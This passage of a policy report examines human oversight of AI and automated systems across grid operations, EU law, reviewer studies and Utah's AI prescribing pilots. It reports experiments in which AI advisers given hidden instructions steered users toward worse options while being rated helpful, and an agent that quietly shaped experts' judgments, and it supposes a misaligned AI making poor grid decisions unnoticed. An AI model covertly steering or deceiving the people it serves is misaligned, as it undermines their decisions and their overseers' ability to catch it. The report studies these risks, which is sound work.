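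The monitor in the simulation measured the true gap directly, and the simulation left out any harm from demoting programs. A bank could monitor its own agents this way but not its competitors', so an exchange or regulator would have to watch the whole market. If demotion took authority away from many trading agents during the same fall in prices, buyers would disappear, as they did in 2010.

Competition could weaken the renewals too. Suppose a bank recertifies each of its 2,000 agents twice a year. At eight hours per review, it needs about 19 full-time reviewers. At half an hour, it needs just over one. Both approaches produce a complete set of certificates, but the second is much cheaper. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that "governance can be theater" and call for independent assessment. Software could enforce the expiry date as reliably as it enforces a credit limit, by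 shutting out any agent whose permission had lapsed. An outside examiner would still have to check whether the reviewers had learned enough about an agent to renew it.

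## Electric grids: automatic control with manual backup

Power plants have to match what customers use from second to second, even when grid operators don't understand what is happening. Operators can't pause the grid to find out what went wrong, the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Grid companies have therefore fully automated the fastest actions and left slower ones to trained staff. Some have also kept equipment that crews can work by hand when the computers fail.

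### Actions too fast for people

When a tree touches a power line, a device called a protective relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. Waiting for someone's approval could let the current destroy the equipment.

The sudden loss of a large power plant leaves only slightly more time. North American grids run at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. When a plant fails, the remaining generators take over its load and slow down, so the frequency drops. At first it falls by roughly

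60 × lost power / (2 × H × running capacity)

hertz per second. H measures the grid's inertia, as the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. Suppose a grid with 50,000 megawatts of running plants and an H of 4 loses 2,000 megawatts. The frequency starts falling by 0.3 hertz a second. In Texas, relays begin cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, and this grid would get there in a little over two seconds if nothing else responded. In practice, batteries respond almost at once, and governors feed more steam, gas or water to the turbines as they slow.

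Solar panels have no spinning parts, so they normally add no inertia. If they supplied half the power in this example, H would fall to about 2 and the grid would reach 59.3 hertz in just over one second. Cleaner grids may therefore need even more automatic control.

None of this requires AI, since relays and governors follow fixed rules. But fixed rules can make a failure worse, because each relay protects a single piece of equipment. On August 14, 2003, overloaded lines in Ohio shut off one after another, and each shutdown pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The final collapse took less than ten minutes and left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power.

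The trouble had begun more slowly. Alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed, and the utility's operators did not notice for more than an hour. American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented the blackout. Operators can order such cuts, but FirstEnergy's did not know they needed to.

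### What operators still decide

People have more to do when an action takes longer:

| Action | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | About a tenth of a second | Relays |
| Steadying the frequency after a plant fails | Seconds | Governors and batteries |
| Dispatch, or setting each plant's output | Every few minutes | Software, with operators watching |
| Deliberate load shedding, or cutting off some customers to save the rest | Minutes | Operators |
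| Restarting after a blackout | Hours or days | Operators and field crews |

Dispatch is largely automated in large power markets. Software typically calculates every five minutes which plants can meet demand most cheaply without overloading a line, and sends them instructions. Human operators supervise the process and can correct the result.

Load shedding keeps a person in the loop. A control center orders utilities to cut a certain amount of demand, which they do by disconnecting neighborhoods in rotation. *Managing periods of bulk power system instability*, by MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, describes regular drills and simulator training meant to speed up the response to such orders.

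Much can depend on this order, as it did in Texas on February 15, 2021. Extreme cold had shut down so many power plants that the grid's frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, barely above the level at which relays would have started disconnecting customers. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, many more plants would have shut down to protect their equipment. Operators ordered large power cuts, and the frequency recovered. The cuts probably prevented a total blackout, but utilities could not rotate the outages as planned, and some homes had no power for days in freezing weather.

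If the operators had done nothing, the relays would have cut customers off anyway. By contrast, if no one approves a payment, the money stays where it is. Waiting for a person is unsafe on a grid, so automatic controls must back up the human decision.

### A license to run the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to staff every position that controls the high-voltage grid in real time with operators who hold a valid certificate. The certificates cover skills such as balancing supply with demand, controlling voltage and handling emergencies. They expire, so operators must renew them to keep their permission to do the job. Someone without a certificate may do these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator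 at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility".

Inspectors can check compliance from work schedules and certificates. Under the standard, any failure to staff a position with a certified operator is a severe violation. American law allows fines of more than $1 million per violation per day.

The rule regulates people and does not mention AI. It requires a company to keep an operator at the desk, but it does not stop that operator from approving an AI's recommendations without checking them.

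A second standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, is meant to ensure that operators can do the work. Each company must list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, review the list every year and train its operators accordingly. It must also verify that each operator can perform their assigned tasks. Companies responsible for the lines and limits that matter most to the wider grid must train operators for emergencies on a simulator or similar technology.

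The standard requires this verification only once for each task, or within six months when a task is new or changes. It sets no minimum number of simulator hours. A company could satisfy it with an operator who passed a test years ago and has let software do the task ever since, although the emergency training might expose the operator's lack of practice.

### How Ukraine got its power back

On December 23, 2015, hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the attack in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based mainly on an American team's interviews with staff. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

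The attackers had apparently stolen employees' passwords. They used the companies' own remote-control software to open circuit breakers, and the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. They then erased files the computers needed to run, disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At one company, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's security center (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity training institute SANS.

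When a cyberattack hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015, the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. Crews drove out, found the open breakers and closed them by hand, restoring power within six hours, as E&E News reported in July 2016. Staff also switched the dispatch center from automatic to manual mode, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. Two months later, though, all three affected companies were still operating under constraints.

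Automation had helped the attackers as well as the companies. E-ISAC and SANS note that the three companies were attractive targets because so many of their breakers could open by remote control. Without the manual controls, the crews would have had to repair or replace damaged electronics before restoring power, which could have taken much longer.

This is good evidence that manual backup works when the computers fail but the breakers and lines are intact. It is weaker evidence that a whole country could run this way, because the outage was small by national standards and the crews had a limited area to cover. In a hypothetical case where each substation takes one crew an hour, ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours but would need 30 hours for 300. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial systems, told E&E News that manual control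 is harder for a utility spread across several states.

Manual operation has its own risks. In December 2016, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, and operators again restored power manually. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays, but the tool failed. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers expected crews to restore power quickly and hoped they would do so without working relays, which could have damaged equipment. Crews therefore need both a switch they can reach and a way to check that the line is safe.

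Manual backup could also help against an AI that makes bad decisions with authority it was granted, not just against attackers who seize control, as in Ukraine. CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Such a plan does not depend on whether the cause is a hacker, a software fault or a misaligned AI. With an AI, the harder part might be deciding to switch to manual control, because operators would notice an unexplained blackout at once but could mistake an AI's poor decisions for normal operation for months.

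### A law to test old technology

The Ukrainian recovery impressed some American officials. Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the utility Southern Company, said at a conference that the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it". Three security specialists proposed putting more people and nonprogrammable controls back into the most important parts of the grid. They recalled a worker called Fred, who slept at a substation and changed settings when told to. But Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of cyberdefense would be "a step backward".

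The attack partly inspired Congress to study the idea through section 5726 of the defense act for fiscal 2020, according to SC Media's *King slips legislation protecting grid from cyberattacks into 2020 defense authorization bill*. The section ordered a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories that energy companies could choose to join. The laboratories were to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, and the statute's text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists analog technology first among these methods. A working group would then develop a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*.

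The department published that strategy in June 2022. It encourages engineers to design equipment so that a hacked computer cannot cause the worst physical damage. For example, a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure works whatever the software does. The strategy promotes training, research and better design, but neither it nor section 5726 requires a utility to keep or install manual controls. American utilities can still remove old switches, including the kind that helped in Ukraine, to save money.

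### What current rules require of AI

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and valves. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, and that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. It says large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

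CISA's most concrete advice is that companies send data out of the control network for the AI to analyze, without giving the AI lasting access back in. An AI connected this way can recommend opening a breaker but cannot send the command. This is a stronger limit than telling the AI to leave the breaker alone, although an operator may still follow a bad recommendation. CISA also advises companies to make sure vendors let them switch AI features off, and to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses.

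Montana considered requiring a fallback. As introduced, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required companies using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for operating without it. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement. The version passed in 2025, the Right to Compute Act, instead requires companies to develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking recognized standards into account. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), they do this "after deploying the system", so the AI may already be running the equipment before the policy exists.

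The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity as high-risk, which means it needs human oversight. But the Act's introductory text describes a safety component as something that protects people or infrastructure and isn't necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that sets the output of power plants might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though its mistakes could cause a blackout.

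None of these rules sets a fixed ceiling on what AI may control:

| Rule | Binding? | Limit on AI acting alone | Fallback to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Advises limiting direct control without a human in the loop | Advises a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for safety components | Human oversight, with no fixed cap | People must be able to intervene or stop the AI, but the Act does not require manual equipment |
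| Montana bill as introduced | Would have been | None | Required, with a tested plan |
| Montana law as passed | Yes | None | Requires only a risk management policy |

### Why grid companies may delegate more

A grid operator usually has no rival in its area, so it cannot lose customers to a competitor that drops human review. This is one reason the certification rule has lasted. The pressure to delegate comes mainly from the complexity of the work. The American Public Power Association, summarizing a NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations, notes that the industry recognizes that the high-voltage grid is growing more complex.

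Small devices add much of that complexity. An operator can telephone a 1,000-megawatt power plant. Replacing it would take 200,000 home batteries supplying 5 kilowatts each, and only software can coordinate that many. Wind and solar output also changes with the weather, so operators have more forecasts to check and more corrections to make.

Financial incentives also favor automation. Many American regulators let utilities earn a profit on equipment but only recover the cost of staff. A utility may therefore prefer new automated equipment to an extra shift of operators or a larger field crew. Companies that own power plants and batteries do compete, and they have already delegated more. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, decides when large batteries should charge or discharge and submits the bids to the power market.

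Grid operators have been more cautious with AI in their control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give operators recommendations so they can decide faster. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator was about to test Genie, generative AI software that analyzes equipment outage reports for staff. In both cases, people still made the decisions, although the magazine reported that Genie could eventually make some itself.

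Even AI advice can change what operators know. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warned in December 2024 that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect the grid. NERC's training standard may not prevent this, because each company writes its own list of tasks. If AI takes over a task and the company removes it from the list, the company may no longer have to train people to do it. NERC could close this gap by requiring companies to keep every automated task on the list as long as operators might have to take it over, and to test operators on it regularly with the AI switched off.

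## European law: a general duty of human oversight

Companies and universities now use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place to study, and the European Union has two general rules for such decisions. One restricts decisions made without human involvement, and the other requires companies to build risky AI systems so that people can supervise them. Few jobs have a rule like the one for North American power companies, which must put a certified operator at every desk that controls the high-voltage grid.

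### What the two laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

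The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either exception could therefore refuse applications automatically and involve an employee only when an applicant objects.

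*Article 14* of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. These systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

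None of this requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop is usually enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second confirmation for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match there can deprive someone of their freedom.

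### When a credit score is the decision

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The CJEU dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score, the company described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

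The court disagreed in December 2023. It reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. It also considered the score's effect significant, because a German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

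A narrower reading would have left borrowers without an explanation of the logic of their scores. SCHUFA would not have had to provide one because it did not formally make the decision, and lenders generally don't have the information to do so. The court therefore considered what actually determined the outcome of the application rather than who had the formal authority to decide it.

The ruling allows credit scores only under one of the three exceptions, and the German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid one. The conclusion also rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as the legal analysis site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The ruling does not specify how heavily a lender has to rely on a score for the rule to apply.

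This is hard to measure from the outside. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants with low scores. At one, a clerk copies the result from the screen. At the other, an officer studies every file and nearly always agrees with the score because it is usually accurate. Their records look the same, and the difference appears only when the score is wrong.

### Delays in Brussels and a looser rule in Britain

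Both European rules bind every company they cover, so a bank cannot lawfully gain an advantage over local rivals by ignoring them. But governments also worry about how their economies compare with others, and since 2025 this has created pressure to ease the rules.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the AI omnibus came into force. It moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

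The delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This is reasonable, because a developer can hardly prove that people can "effectively" oversee its system until someone has defined the word. The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but added some duties, including a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

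The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The 16-month delay therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

A second proposal, the European Commission's November 2025 draft on data protection law, would change Article 22 itself. It would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if a bank employee could have assessed the application.

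National governments agreed their position on the proposal on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The proposal then headed into negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in early December.

Supporters say simpler rules will make Europe more competitive. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, promised to simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

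The critics mostly object to the package as a whole. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. The technologist Robin Berjon accepts that Europe's rules have become too complex, but argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that more of the changes would defeat their stated aims than achieve them. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German site Netzpolitik, cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used data requests to defend their rights at work. Without access to their data, workers may be unable to tell whether a manager or a program made a decision.

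Britain has already gone further. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a rule that generally permits fully automated decisions. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation. Critics such as the Open Rights Group objected that this leaves people to protect themselves.

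If a lender automatically refuses 10,000 applications and 3% of the applicants complain, an employee looks at only 300 cases. The other 9,700 people may include some who had a good case but did not know it. However, the British law is clearer than Article 22 in one respect. It treats a decision as fully automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement", which a token signature does not provide.

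| Rule | Starting point | What people can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Prohibits fully automated significant decisions, with three exceptions | Affected people can usually ask for a human and contest the result | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act Article 14 | Permits high-risk AI if people can oversee it | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products |
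| British law of 2025 | Permits most fully automated decisions | Affected people can ask for a human and contest the result | In force since February 2026 |

### Does the person in the loop decide?

All three rules assume that a person who looks at a machine's decision will notice if it is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, often with discouraging results. In flight simulators, professional pilots missed problems that the automated system had not flagged, or followed its faulty prompts. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, their error rates were around 55%, even though they had the information they needed in front of them.

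Experience does not reliably help human overseers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the score.

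In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants delegated fully to the AI in only 12.2% of 392 trials. They chose to verify its work in 58.7% and rejected its help in 29.1%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they kept some control about four times out of five.

But a person who chooses to check may still miss the mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they supervised AI agents. The supervisors ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects far more often on some tasks than on others. A supervisor's confidence, or a log showing that he ran tests, is therefore poor evidence that the oversight worked.

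Mistakes can also come from an AI adviser that works against the user. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people considered everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the financial scenarios, most people still called them helpful: 86.8% for the simpler version and 78.9% for one that also used known influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

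### The experts and the coin flip

An AI can also influence a decision without giving bad advice. In the Anthropic paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals trained in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. The professionals worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then recommended whether to expand or end the program.

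During the analysis, every analyst faced four choices, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favor for each choice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

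The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a position switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

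The agent's side in the final decision, whether to expand or end the program, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. So an analyst could make the final decision personally after the agent had largely settled it.

Because both answers were defensible, the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent. The trial shows that they deferred on matters of judgment, not that they would accept a bad proposal. The instruction to favor one side was also artificial, the task was new to the analysts, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. In practice, no one flips a coin to decide which side the agent should favor, but even without instructions it picked the same five options in 91% of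 runs. If thousands of analysts use the same model, its tendencies could shape all their work, and their agreement might look like independent confirmation.

The agent may also have improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, found serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to (凤凰网, *现实版“思想钢印”！*, 2026), so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company could reasonably accept less human influence in return for fewer errors, but it would be wrong to call the result an independent human decision.

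People resist AI more when they have firm opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 21 points. An official who reviews hundreds of unfamiliar cases is probably more like the analysts than like these users, because he has no opinion on a case until he opens the file, and the AI's recommendation may be the first thing he sees in it.

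### Oversight as a place to put the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued from this kind of evidence that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. For example, an official who would never let a program deny benefits by itself may approve the same program if a caseworker has to sign its decisions.

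Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This process would probably stop some bad systems, but it would be slow, and it gives no guidance on systems that agencies already have.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

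In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators criticized her inattention, but also found that Uber's software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly and that the company had not properly guarded against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that automation bias makes people do badly.

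A bank could use its loan officers in the same way. European law offers some protection against this, because the GDPR's fines fall on the company and can reach 4% of its worldwide revenue. But the bank can still blame the officer internally, and it may tell a customer who sues that a trained employee reviewed the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that a manager named as responsible must understand the system and be able to change it. An officer who only has time to click "approve" does not meet either condition.

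### Planting errors

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence is a reason to test overseers, not to give up on them. The simplest method is to mix flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this with X-ray software that inserts images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

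A bank officer might sign 400 payments a day but examine only 20. If a tester hides 20 flawed payments among the 400, this officer will catch one on average, while a colleague who examines every payment and recognizes 90% of flaws will catch 18. The test reveals this difference in a day, even though the two officers' signatures look identical.

Showing that an officer catches flaws reliably takes more evidence. An officer who catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of flaws in the long run. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, the tester needs to see 59 catches out of 59. The tester also has to count the good payments that the officer rejects, because an officer who rejected every payment would catch every flaw.

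Such tests could also determine how much work to give each reviewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls it crucial to find out how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A bank could gradually raise an officer's workload and stop when the catch rate began to fall.

Testing reviewers with planted errors has limits. People find rare targets harder to spot, so a test with many planted errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The tester also needs a way to stop a planted payment that the officer approves. Finally, testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and a misaligned AI might make ones that nobody expects.

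The method would also have found nothing wrong in Anthropic's trial, because none of the options was an error. The coin flip used in the trial is a better test for such cases. When two options are equally acceptable, an institution could occasionally have its AI recommend one at random and measure how often staff follow the recommendation. A rate near 50% would mean the staff were deciding for themselves, but at 86% a court applying the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment might conclude that the AI was making the decisions.

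Article 14 requires no such test and sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, and that compliance tests will be complex. The technical standards that companies are waiting for could include a test and a pass mark. An outside examiner should choose the planted errors, since a company testing its own staff has an incentive to choose errors that are easy to find. If the company then cut its review time to keep up with a faster rival, the examiner could see the catch rate fall.

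## Permits granted in stages: AI prescribing and driverless cars

European law lets a company give an AI system wide authority from the start, as long as people can oversee it. Utah grants authority more gradually to AI that prescribes medicine, and California does the same for driverless cars. The AI starts with little authority and gets more if it performs well, and the state can take that authority back.

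An AI's authority can also shrink when the AI has not changed. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent should have authority only while current evidence justifies it, and only up to a limit set by people. For example, an agent that passed its tests in calm markets could lose its permission to trade alone when prices start to swing, because the tests no longer apply. Shajari has tried this only with simulated trading. Real permits are cruder and mostly widen after a set number of cases.

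### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The aim is to collect evidence before the state changes its laws permanently.

The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with a company called Doctronic. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

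In October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, went further with an AI that diagnoses acne from photographs and set questions, and then issues a first prescription. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It must block patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

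The agreements for Doctronic and Nolla both relax human review in three steps. The figures for Doctronic come from the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) and a later amendment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's agreement.

| Step | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
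|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

The state describes some details of the acne pilot differently. It says two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and that the last step involves monthly samples of at least 10%. It also says the pilot can move beyond the first step only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed one of the exclusions.

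This condition is less demanding than it sounds. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot. Physicians who see the AI's proposal first may also be inclined to accept it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial were. A reviewer who approved everything would produce a perfect agreement rate, which would then count as evidence that the reviewer could be removed. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would be safer.

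Nolla's permit ends on October 5, 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the company's plan, so the state cannot tighten the plan without Nolla's consent. But the office says it may end any of these agreements at any time and for any reason. Companies have no property right in taking part, which should make ending a pilot harder to challenge. Nolla must also report a severe injury, a critical failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer prescribe alone, and physicians go back to approving everything.

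### Results of the renewal pilot

Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 prescription renewal requests that patients made between January and September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on data that local journalists obtained. The AI may have passed many difficult cases to doctors, as intended, or patients may have given up partway.

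In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. That would be about 2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians are helping the state check these claims. In earlier analyses of individual cases, which the state summarized on its website, Doctronic rated the reported incidents "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

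The AI may miss some dangers because it lacks the relevant data. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on Doctronic's list, requires regular blood tests. The AI asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that it has access to the results. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewing physician with the same information could approve the same mistake, and their matching decisions would count as agreement.

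In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason was fair at the time but would not apply to the later steps. The board can only advise, so the decision to stop the pilot rests with the office that approved it. That office's goals include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

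The state has nevertheless tightened the rules. Doctronic's AI could originally leave the first step after 250 renewals in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. If only completed renewals count, at most two groups could have qualified by September. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. In Nolla's agreement, the office barred the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for medical harm, whereas Doctronic's terms cap the damages a patient can claim.

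### Waymo loses the freeways

California also permits driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which opens the cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

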